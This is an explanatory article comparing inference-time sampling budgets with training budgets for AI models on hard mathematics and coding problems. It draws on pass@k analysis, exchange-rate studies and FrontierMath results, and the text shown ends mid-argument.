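# Can more attempts replace more training? Inference and training budgets on hard open problems

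## Samples, training and tiers of difficulty

To get an AI model to solve more problems, developers can pay for further training or for more computation when the model attempts each problem. The extra computation lets the model try many times, reason for longer or work as a team of several copies. For problems that nobody has yet solved, researchers disagree about how far the second option can replace the first.

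*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, with up to $300 of computation per attempt. Four models settled none of them, and the newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, settled two. Suppose a laboratory owns one of the four and wants to settle one particular conjecture. It could buy a thousand more attempts for up to $300,000, or put the money towards a better model. The right choice depends on whether its current model would succeed once in a thousand attempts or never, and one failed attempt is consistent with either.

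### What each budget buys

The training budget is the computation, data and research effort that go into a model before it attempts the problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A computer can score attempts at mathematics or programming problems by comparing an answer with the known one or by running the code, so developers can repeat this process on a very large scale.

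Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Governments use this measure to decide which models to regulate. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite thresholds of 10^25 FLOP of training in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a United States framework.

The sample budget is the computation a model uses while trying to solve one problem, also known as inference. People measure it in attempts, tokens, FLOP or dollars. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model performs roughly two operations per token for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), plus a term that grows with the length of the text. Leaving the length term aside, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP to write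 10,000 tokens. A training run at the European threshold uses as much computation as about seven billion attempts of that size. This comparison makes sampling look more economical than it is, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it on every problem, whereas each new problem needs its own sample budget.

The simplest way to use a sample budget is to run the model many times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model draws each token at random from a list of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that for one small model a low temperature worked best with a single attempt and a much higher one with a hundred, since varied attempts help more when only one has to succeed.

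The user can also let a single attempt run longer. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, a model may use up to a million tokens per question to reason and run small programs before answering. In the attempts on the Erdős conjectures, which could last 72 hours, the model worked as an agent, meaning that it ran in a loop with tools such as a command line and an algebra system, and it could hand parts of the work to subordinate agents. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026 took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

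Chen and colleagues tested both more training and more attempts in an early experiment with Codex, a set of GPT language models trained further on public computer code. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each. Additional training on correct, self-contained functions raised that to 37.7%. A hundred attempts per problem helped more, raising it to 70.2% without the additional training. But GPT models without the training on code solved close to 0% with either one attempt or a hundred. The value of a hundred attempts can therefore depend heavily on the training that came before them, although these problems were easy by present standards and the results are weak evidence about research mathematics.

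Separating the two budgets has since become harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its general capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. These models have had more reinforcement learning and also spend more tokens on each problem, so the faster growth is evidence for the combination of training and inference.

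### Verifiers and Lean

A thousand attempts that include one correct answer are of little use without a way to identify it. A verifier distinguishes correct attempts from wrong ones. It can be a known answer, a set of software tests, a proof checker, an expert or a laboratory experiment. In the programming study, the version of Codex with further training produced at least one working function within a hundred attempts for 77.5% of the problems, and the tests identified it. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it worked for 44.5% of the problems.

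For proofs, the most important verifier is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Lean's kernel, which does the checking, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and what came before. On the Erdős conjectures, a model had to prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program, Comparator, then confirmed that the model had proved the identical statement and added no axioms of its own, and that the kernel accepted the proof when it was rerun from scratch. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant.

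This certainty can require a lot of extra work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model settled in an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test, so a failure is weaker evidence of mathematical inability than it looks.

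### Pass@k and the cost of rare success

Let p be the success chance, the probability that a single attempt by a given model solves a given problem. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a thousand attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts (roughly 3/p for small p), which would cost $900,000 for one problem at $300 an attempt. A better model with p = 0.01 would need about 300 attempts and $90,000, if its attempts cost the same. If p is exactly zero, no number of attempts will solve the problem.

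Researchers seldom know p, and they usually report an average over many problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. One could measure it by making k attempts at each problem and counting the problems solved, but the result would vary a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

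1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one, and the average of this over the problems is the estimate of pass@k.

Suppose that one of 200 attempts is correct. Exactly half of all groups of 100 include that attempt, so the estimate for k = 100 is 0.5. Putting c/n in place of p in the simpler formula gives 0.39. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased, and on average its estimates are too low. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that their own estimator assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same model and that n is reasonably large relative to k. Attempts by agents that read one another's notes are not independent. And since k cannot exceed n, the formula gives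 no estimate for budgets larger than the one actually used.

Brown and colleagues use the related term coverage for the share of problems in a set that at least one attempt has solved. Averages of this kind can hide whether more attempts would solve more problems. Suppose a model attempts two sets of 100 problems. In the first set, it always solves 63 and can never solve the other 37. In the second, it has a 0.001 chance of solving each problem on any given attempt. Pass@1000 is 63% for both sets, but with 2,000 attempts per problem the first stays at 63% and the second rises to 86%.

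The example separates two properties of a model. Its reach is the set of problems it can solve at some realistic sample budget, and its reliability is how often it solves a problem within that reach. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra again on the Erdős conjectures, less systematically and often with more money, it settled number 74 in all six attempts and number 548 in one of three. Both are within its reach, but a single attempt at number 548 could easily have suggested otherwise. Reach also depends on what budget counts as realistic. The model disproved number 1 twice, but the successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384, both above the benchmark's limit of $300.

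### Two meanings of "tier"

Much of the argument about samples and training concerns tiers, which are groups of problems of similar difficulty. People define tiers in two ways, and the evidence means something different under each definition.

The first way relies on experts' judgement. The problems in FrontierMath have known but unpublished answers, and mathematicians sorted them into tiers before any model was scored. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* counts 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the harder ones take days. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The current version dates from 12 June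 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Older results come from a version with 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

Epoch AI also keeps a separate collection of unsolved problems, and the word "tier" there refers to importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out four grades, which an editorial board of mathematicians assigns:

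| Grade | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | It settles a question at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as typical output |
| Major Advance | People across a broad field, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians would want to know of it, whatever their own area |

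A problem's importance is a poor guide to its difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that a small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famously difficult problem. So a model that solves a "Breakthrough" before a "Solid Result" has not necessarily solved the harder problem first.

The other way to define tiers is by the order in which models solve problems. When GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, The Decoder reported that no model had previously solved four of those 15, and these four might be called a new tier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, using models' scores to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one numerical scale. This works well for tracking progress over time because nobody has to guess in advance what a machine will find hard.

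The order in which models solve problems is poor evidence that training unlocks tiers of difficulty. Suppose an older model solves a certain problem with probability 0.001 per attempt and a newer one with probability 0.1. If each makes ten attempts, the newer model will probably solve the problem and the older one almost certainly will not. An observer who sorts problems by order of solution would then put this one in a tier that the newer model unlocked, even though the older model would very likely have solved it with 3,000 attempts. If a tier is defined as the problems that only better-trained models have solved so far, then the claim that better training unlocks tiers is true by definition, and no experiment can test it.

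To make the claim falsifiable, researchers have to set the difficulty bands beforehand, on grounds other than the models' results, and then give the weaker model a far larger sample budget. If it begins to solve problems in the harder band as the budget grows, samples have replaced training. If it still solves only problems in the easier band, training has supplied something that those samples could not. Tiers set by experts meet the first requirement, but models and mathematicians may find different problems hard, so a blurred boundary in the results may only mean that the experts drew it in the wrong place.

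### Three answers

One answer is that more samples can replace more training. Brown and colleagues point out that, in the limit, a model that assigns some probability to every possible text solves every problem with unlimited attempts. They also find large gains at budgets people can afford.

A second answer is that training decides which problems a model can solve, while repeated attempts mostly help it succeed more often on problems already within its reach. Supporters point to repeated runs whose results level off. They also cite an estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of October 2025.

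The third answer is that training makes extra inference more useful. A weak model soon stops gaining from more attempts or longer reasoning, while a better-trained one can use the same extra computation to find solutions. A laboratory that wants to solve hard problems therefore has reason to increase both budgets together.

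## The view that more samples can replace more training

People who hold this view rely on the fact that, if p is above zero, a model that keeps trying will eventually succeed, provided that a verifier can identify the successful attempt. In their view, a weaker model differs from a stronger one mainly in how many attempts it needs. If it needs ten times as many, it is still cheaper if each attempt costs less than a tenth as much.

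In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Noam Brown (2026) argued for spending far more on inference. Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, asked what inference cost people would accept for new life-saving drugs or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked on a question for seconds, and its successor, o3, for minutes. Systems built around the models of 2026 run for days or weeks, and Brown sees room to increase inference much further.

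This reasoning alone does not show that samples can replace training, because p can be above zero but too small for any budget. The view therefore depends on measurements of how many extra attempts make up for a given amount of missing training.

### An exchange rate from a board game

An early measurement came from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to explore how the game might continue. Jones could use the training budget for a larger network or a longer training run. During play, Jones could vary the number of positions the search examined before each move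 from 1 to 512.

Jones then compared programs of equal strength on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less search, down to a search of a single position. Jones had expected playing to take much less computation than training and was surprised that one could replace the other at such an even rate. Jones suggests that this is because a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

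Another of Jones's results fits the sampling view well. A Hex program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of their games. The same win rate occurs in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. A stronger Hex player may therefore be one that has in effect sampled more strategies, although Jones treats the match as a possible coincidence.

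These results lead to a general definition. Let S(T, I) be the performance of a system with training computation T and inference computation I per problem, for example the share of a set of problems that it solves. If a developer cuts training by a factor a, the exchange rate is the factor b for which

S(T/a, b × I) = S(T, I).

In Hex, b is about 15 when a = 10. If no value of b satisfies the equation, no number of samples can make up for the cut in training.

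Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the idea to language models in 2023, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They examined five techniques, including tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training or inference compute about tenfold in exchange for a somewhat more than tenfold increase in the other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* has a more recent comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one model needed 111,300 tokens, and another with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million.

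| Setting | Cut in training | Extra inference that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hex on a 9×9 board (Jones) | 10 times | about 15 times |
| Science questions, at a score of 70% (MIRI) | 10 times | about 14 times |
| Most language tasks (Epoch AI) | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps (Epoch AI) | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Code and formal proofs with cheap checking (Epoch AI) | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

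The last row matters most for open problems in mathematics but has the weakest support. Villalobos and Atkinson reached it by extending a curve over twice the range of the data they fitted it to, and they say they have low confidence in the result. In their data on Minerva, a language model that answered easier mathematics questions, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even when a single correct answer among them counted as success. They suspect that gains in code generation would also level off with enough attempts.

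Tree search, too, can replace training only up to a point. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments and found that the scope for trading one for the other shrank to nothing as programs approached perfect play. Larger networks alone did not reach perfect play either, and the strongest programs needed both more training and more search.

### The cost of one problem and of a million

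Even a poor exchange rate can be worth accepting, depending on how many problems the model will have to solve. If it will attempt n problems, the total computation is

T + n × I.

Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training and 10^18 FLOP to solve each problem, or about seven million tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. A developer could instead train a weaker model with 10^24 FLOP and compensate with 30 times as much inference, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP per problem. This factor of 30 is near the middle of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson give for most language tasks.

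| Problems to solve | Total for the stronger model | Total for the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The weaker model needs a tenth of the stronger model's total computation to solve one problem, but almost three times as much to solve a million. The totals are equal at about 310,000 problems. For a single problem, the weaker model could use up to nine million times as much inference before the stronger model required less computation overall. The sampling view is therefore most attractive for rare and valuable problems. A company answering everyday questions for the public cannot afford 30 times the inference on each one, but someone who wants one particular theorem might accept a much higher ratio.

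The comparison assumes that neither model exists yet. If the stronger model is already available, its developer has paid for the training, and using the weaker one costs 30 times more per problem. Laboratories also train new models for millions of paying customers, so an improved model may become available for open problems at little extra cost. The argument for more samples is therefore strongest for someone who has the best existing model and cannot wait for the next one.

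A developer who expects to rely on repeated attempts can choose the model's size and the amount of training text to suit. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed separate budgets for training and inference, then looked for the best combination of model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so the same inference budget allows more attempts. Across eight tasks, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual guideline of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result may not carry over to frontier systems. In their calculation, planning for more attempts changes how a developer should use the training budget but gives no reason to cut it. Epoch AI likewise concluded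 that a laboratory should spend similar amounts on training and inference if the two budgets can substitute for each other.

### Up to ten thousand attempts

The best-known evidence for repeated sampling in language models comes from Brown and colleagues, who tested it on five sets of problems: two of school mathematics and one each of theorem proving in Lean, competitive programming and real software bugs. They ran up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, or up to 250 for the software bugs, where each attempt involved a long exchange with programming tools.

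Some very weak models improved greatly with more attempts. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, correctly answered 0.27% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with one attempt at each, and 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Part of that gain may come from lucky guesses, because only the final answer had to be correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to simpler problems by a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them, but we can infer little from that about the far weaker Pythia-160M.

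Programming problems are harder to solve by a lucky guess. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. All eight Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. If so, the extra attempts did nothing to make up for the missing training.

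For the real software faults, in a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. The price comparison is more directly useful to a buyer:

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
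| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

At equal inference computation, the better model size depended on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on both sets of school mathematics problems and on the Lean problems, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts, with attempts on a logarithmic axis, for models from the same family. The curves had similar shapes but were shifted sideways, so a weak and a strong model needed to multiply their attempts by about the same factor to move from one level of coverage to another. One would expect this pattern if extra attempts could replace training, at least over the range they tested.

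All of these figures depend on a verifier. The software results use the benchmark's own tests both to find a working solution and to score it, an advantage that a programmer fixing a new fault would not have. For the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried to select answers without using the known ones, by taking either the most common answer or the one rated highest by a reward model, a separate model trained to judge answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A vote will not select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. More samples can therefore replace training on an unsolved problem only if there is a much better verifier than a vote.

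A newer experiment is a fairer test of what a user could achieve. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter coding model eight attempts at each task and a related 32-billion-parameter model one attempt. They used some tests to choose among the eight programs and separate tests to score the chosen one.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
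|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model also finished between 1.3 and 5.9 times faster on the same hardware. A chip spends much of its time loading a model's parameters from memory. It can use each loaded parameter for all eight attempts, so eight attempts take much less than eight times as long as one.

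Galanti and colleagues say their result holds only if correct solutions remain reachable within a modest number of retries. This condition held on BigCodeBench, where the larger model led by 8.7 percentage points with one attempt but by only 1.4 points when each model had 50 attempts and any correct one counted, so most of its lead came from greater reliability. On LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are harder for these models, the larger model still led by 5.7 points after 50 attempts, and even 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks. Therefore, even where the smaller model with eight attempts matches the larger model with one, the larger model would solve more tasks than the smaller one if it also had more attempts.

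The choice of tests also mattered. When a compressed version of the smaller model had to write its own tests, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the larger model on the four benchmarks with eight attempts.

### Least benefit on the hardest questions

Brown et al. and Galanti et al. mostly compared inference budgets with each other and left out training. Snell, Lee et al. (2024) included both in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 that used extra inference with a model about 14 times larger that answered each MATH question once. The smaller model could revise its answers repeatedly, or search through possible solutions using a reward model that scored individual steps.

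To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues calculated how much inference the smaller model could use before the total computation was equal. Training on D_pretrain tokens takes about 6 × N × D_pretrain operations for a model with N parameters, and writing D_inference tokens takes about 2 × N × D_inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and sees the same training text, the smaller one can multiply its inference by

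M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1).

With M = 14, the result depends heavily on the ratio of tokens the models generate over their lifetimes to tokens they were trained on. At a ratio of 0.16, the smaller model can use about 258 times its normal inference. That multiple falls to about 63 at a ratio of 0.79 and about 16 at a ratio of 22. For a single open problem, the ratio is tiny and the multiple is very large, for the same reason as in the example of one problem and a million.

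Within these allowances, the smaller model often did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and computation was better spent on pretraining. Snell and colleagues concluded that inference and pretraining computation are not exchangeable one for one. They add that extra inference works best on questions already within a model's capabilities. This suggests that it may be less useful on problems that no model has yet solved.

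The objection is serious, but the experiment is less decisive than it first appears. Snell and colleagues defined difficulty by the smaller model's success rate over 2,048 attempts, so the hardest fifth contains the questions on which it had done worst. If p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 0.0001, then 258 independent attempts have only a 2.5% chance of including a success. We would therefore expect little improvement on such questions whether p is very small or exactly zero. In the study by Brown and colleagues, which used other questions from MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% after the first hundred attempts, so the model eventually solved many questions that it had failed a hundred times.

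Better methods of using inference have also improved results since 2024. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with the best strategy for each case, a model with one billion parameters scored higher than one with 405 billion on 500 MATH questions. The best strategy depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the question. The reward model also has to be trained, so these systems still need a training budget. Snell and colleagues also had to train PaLM 2 specially to revise its answers and to judge individual steps.

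None of these replies changes the fact that the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even after 10,000 attempts. Questions from school competitions are also very different from research mathematics.

### Gains on a logarithmic axis

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, about cost, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Developers often show charts on which scores rise in a straight line as inference increases, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by ten, so steady gains require exponentially growing costs. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord observes that reasoning models often improve from about 20% to 80% on a benchmark when inference grows a hundredfold. If the first 30 percentage points raise the cost of a question from $1 to $10, the next 30 raise it from $10 to $100.

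Ord considers exponentially rising costs typical of brute force, and finds it hard to tell from the published charts how much better than brute force the reasoning models are. For example, the most expensive version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. It also used more than a thousand times as much inference as the cheapest version of o1, so its higher score is weak evidence of how much the model itself had improved.

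This is a strong objection to using large sample budgets for everyday work, but it has less force for a single valuable problem. While p × k is small, doubling the attempts at one problem almost doubles the chance of solving it. With p = 0.001, the chance is about 9.5% after 100 attempts and 18% after 200. The logarithmic pattern appears in averages over many problems, because the ones that remain unsolved tend to have smaller and smaller chances of success. Someone who cares about one theorem needs to know p for that theorem, which can't be read from the slope of a benchmark chart. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that logarithmic returns would matter much less if a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, although its author is unsure whether it could.

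Ord estimates that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. He bases this on slopes read from OpenAI's charts, which have no numbers on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin and that training methods have probably improved since. Pretraining is more efficient. Ord infers from work by Jones and Epoch AI that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference. The rate that Jones measured in Hex would give a 225-fold increase if it held over two tenfold increases in training.

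In the same reply, Epoch AI argues that high inference costs do not last, because the price of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Noam Brown is more optimistic and suggests in his lecture that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 next year. At Epoch AI's rate, it would still cost at least $100,000.

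Falling prices help anyone who can wait, but they are poor evidence that samples can replace training. Cheaper chips account for some of the fall, and much of the rest comes from better-trained models that need fewer tokens or fewer parameters for the same work. Ord suggests comparing whole curves of performance against inference, including how each model does at the same cost. If a new model's curve is only shifted towards lower costs, the old model could have reached the same scores with a constant multiple of the computation. But if the new curve levels off at a higher score, the old model could not have reached that score with any multiple.

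## The view that training decides which problems can be solved

People who hold the second view think that a model's curve levels off, often after only a few dozen attempts, and that solving the remaining problems then requires a better-trained model.

People who hold this view argue that every attempt draws on the same training. If a problem needs an idea the model almost never produces, or if the model makes the same mistake each time, a thousand attempts will probably fail in much the same way. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a possible example. The mathematician who wrote one of the unsolved problems thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it.

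The Pythia models that solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts fit this pattern, but they were tiny. The main evidence about frontier models comes from FrontierMath.

### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Earlier experiments suggested that the share of problems solved at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. If this pattern continued, enough attempts would solve every problem, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tested this with 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one.

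Epoch AI used its standard scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions, tools and limits, with ten times the usual token allowance. A software bug caused GPT-5 to run at medium reasoning effort instead of the intended high. This probably made little difference, since the two settings scored 25% and 27% in single runs with the usual allowance.

Epoch AI also graded 16 runs by ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

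| Attempts per problem | GPT-5: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent: solved at least once | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling of attempts added about one point less than the one before, whereas logarithmic growth would add the same number of points each time. Epoch AI extended this trend to a gain of 0.5 points at 64 attempts and none after that, and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. If each gain is instead about 0.7 times the one before, all future gains add up to roughly four points, and the ceiling is still about 50%.

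The end of the curve depends on very few problems. Going from 16 attempts to 32 raised the number solved from 130 to 134, and two more successes would have made that gain about as large as the previous one. The slowdown across the whole series is much clearer than the point where the curve stops rising. Epoch AI acknowledges that the true curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. Probably few of the unsolved problems needed only another hundred attempts, although GPT-5 could still have a very small chance of solving them.

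### From one model to "less than 70%"

Other models from the same period might have solved problems that GPT-5 never did, so Epoch AI combined all 127 of its FrontierMath runs. These included the runs by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, 52 runs of various models from its public benchmark pages, and 20 runs of o4-mini. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

At least two of the six groups solved 140 of those 165 problems. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other group had solved. Models from different companies mostly solved the same problems, as we would expect if the general state of training determined which ones were solvable.

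ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other group solved. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, since some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure results. If so, the other models lacked information that a tool could supply without further training, and which problems a model can solve depends on its tools as well as its training.

Epoch AI then estimated how many more problems all these models might solve with unlimited attempts:

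| Step | Addition (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Problems already solved by some model | | 57% |
| More attempts by GPT-5 | about 1 | 58% |
| More attempts by ChatGPT Agent | 6 | 64% |
| More attempts by all other models | 6 | 70% |

The first two additions come from extending the curves. Epoch AI had no comparable curve for the other models, so it assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent and that none of the newly solved problems would overlap. Both assumptions raise the total, which is why the title says "less than 70%". Epoch AI set aside another 10% of the benchmark for problems that might contain errors and concluded that about 20% was probably out of reach.

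### New solutions on Tier 4

If training determines which problems a model can solve, new models should solve problems on which every earlier model failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an early case. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation per question, attempted the 48 private problems in Tier 4 twice. It solved six (13%) in each run and eight in total. It solved four problems in both runs, including one that no other model had solved. The number of Tier 4 problems solved by any model rose to nine.

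GPT-5 Pro solved this problem in both of its attempts, which suggests that the problem was fairly easy for it. But its advantage over GPT-5 may come from its larger sample budget, so the result is only weak evidence that training made the difference.

The October study proposed a more general test. If later models improve mainly on problems that some model has already solved, they have become more reliable, whereas improvement on problems that no model has solved means they can solve a wider range. Two later records on Tier 4 showed both kinds of improvement. Besides the four new problems mentioned earlier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 that Epoch AI had already seen other models solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, or 18 problems, of which only one was new. For that one, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's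 author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Epoch AI also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4. Together, those runs solved 38% of the problems, the same share as one run of GPT-5.4 Pro, and one run solved another problem that no model had solved before. Advocates of sampling can cite that solution, since it took several attempts to find.

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in a single run, more than GPT-5 had solved in 32 runs. This supports the view that training decides which problems can be solved, but 50% is below the 57% that the models of October 2025 had solved between them, so GPT-5.4 Pro may only have been more reliable on those same problems.

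### How faulty problems can create a ceiling

These results all come from the original version of FrontierMath, which turned out to contain many more errors than anyone had assumed. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, and its allowance of 10% was meant to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed in June:

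| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If the answer on file is wrong, the grader rejects correct solutions however many attempts the model makes. The same happens if the problem is misstated and a model correctly answers the question as written. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records both kinds of error. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a faulty grader on one Tier 4 problem and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, which had all answered correctly. It also found that several models had correctly solved a public problem as stated, although the statement was wrong.

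Suppose that a fraction f of the problems are faulty and that the grader never accepts an answer to any of them. Then

measured coverage = (1 − f) × coverage of the sound problems.

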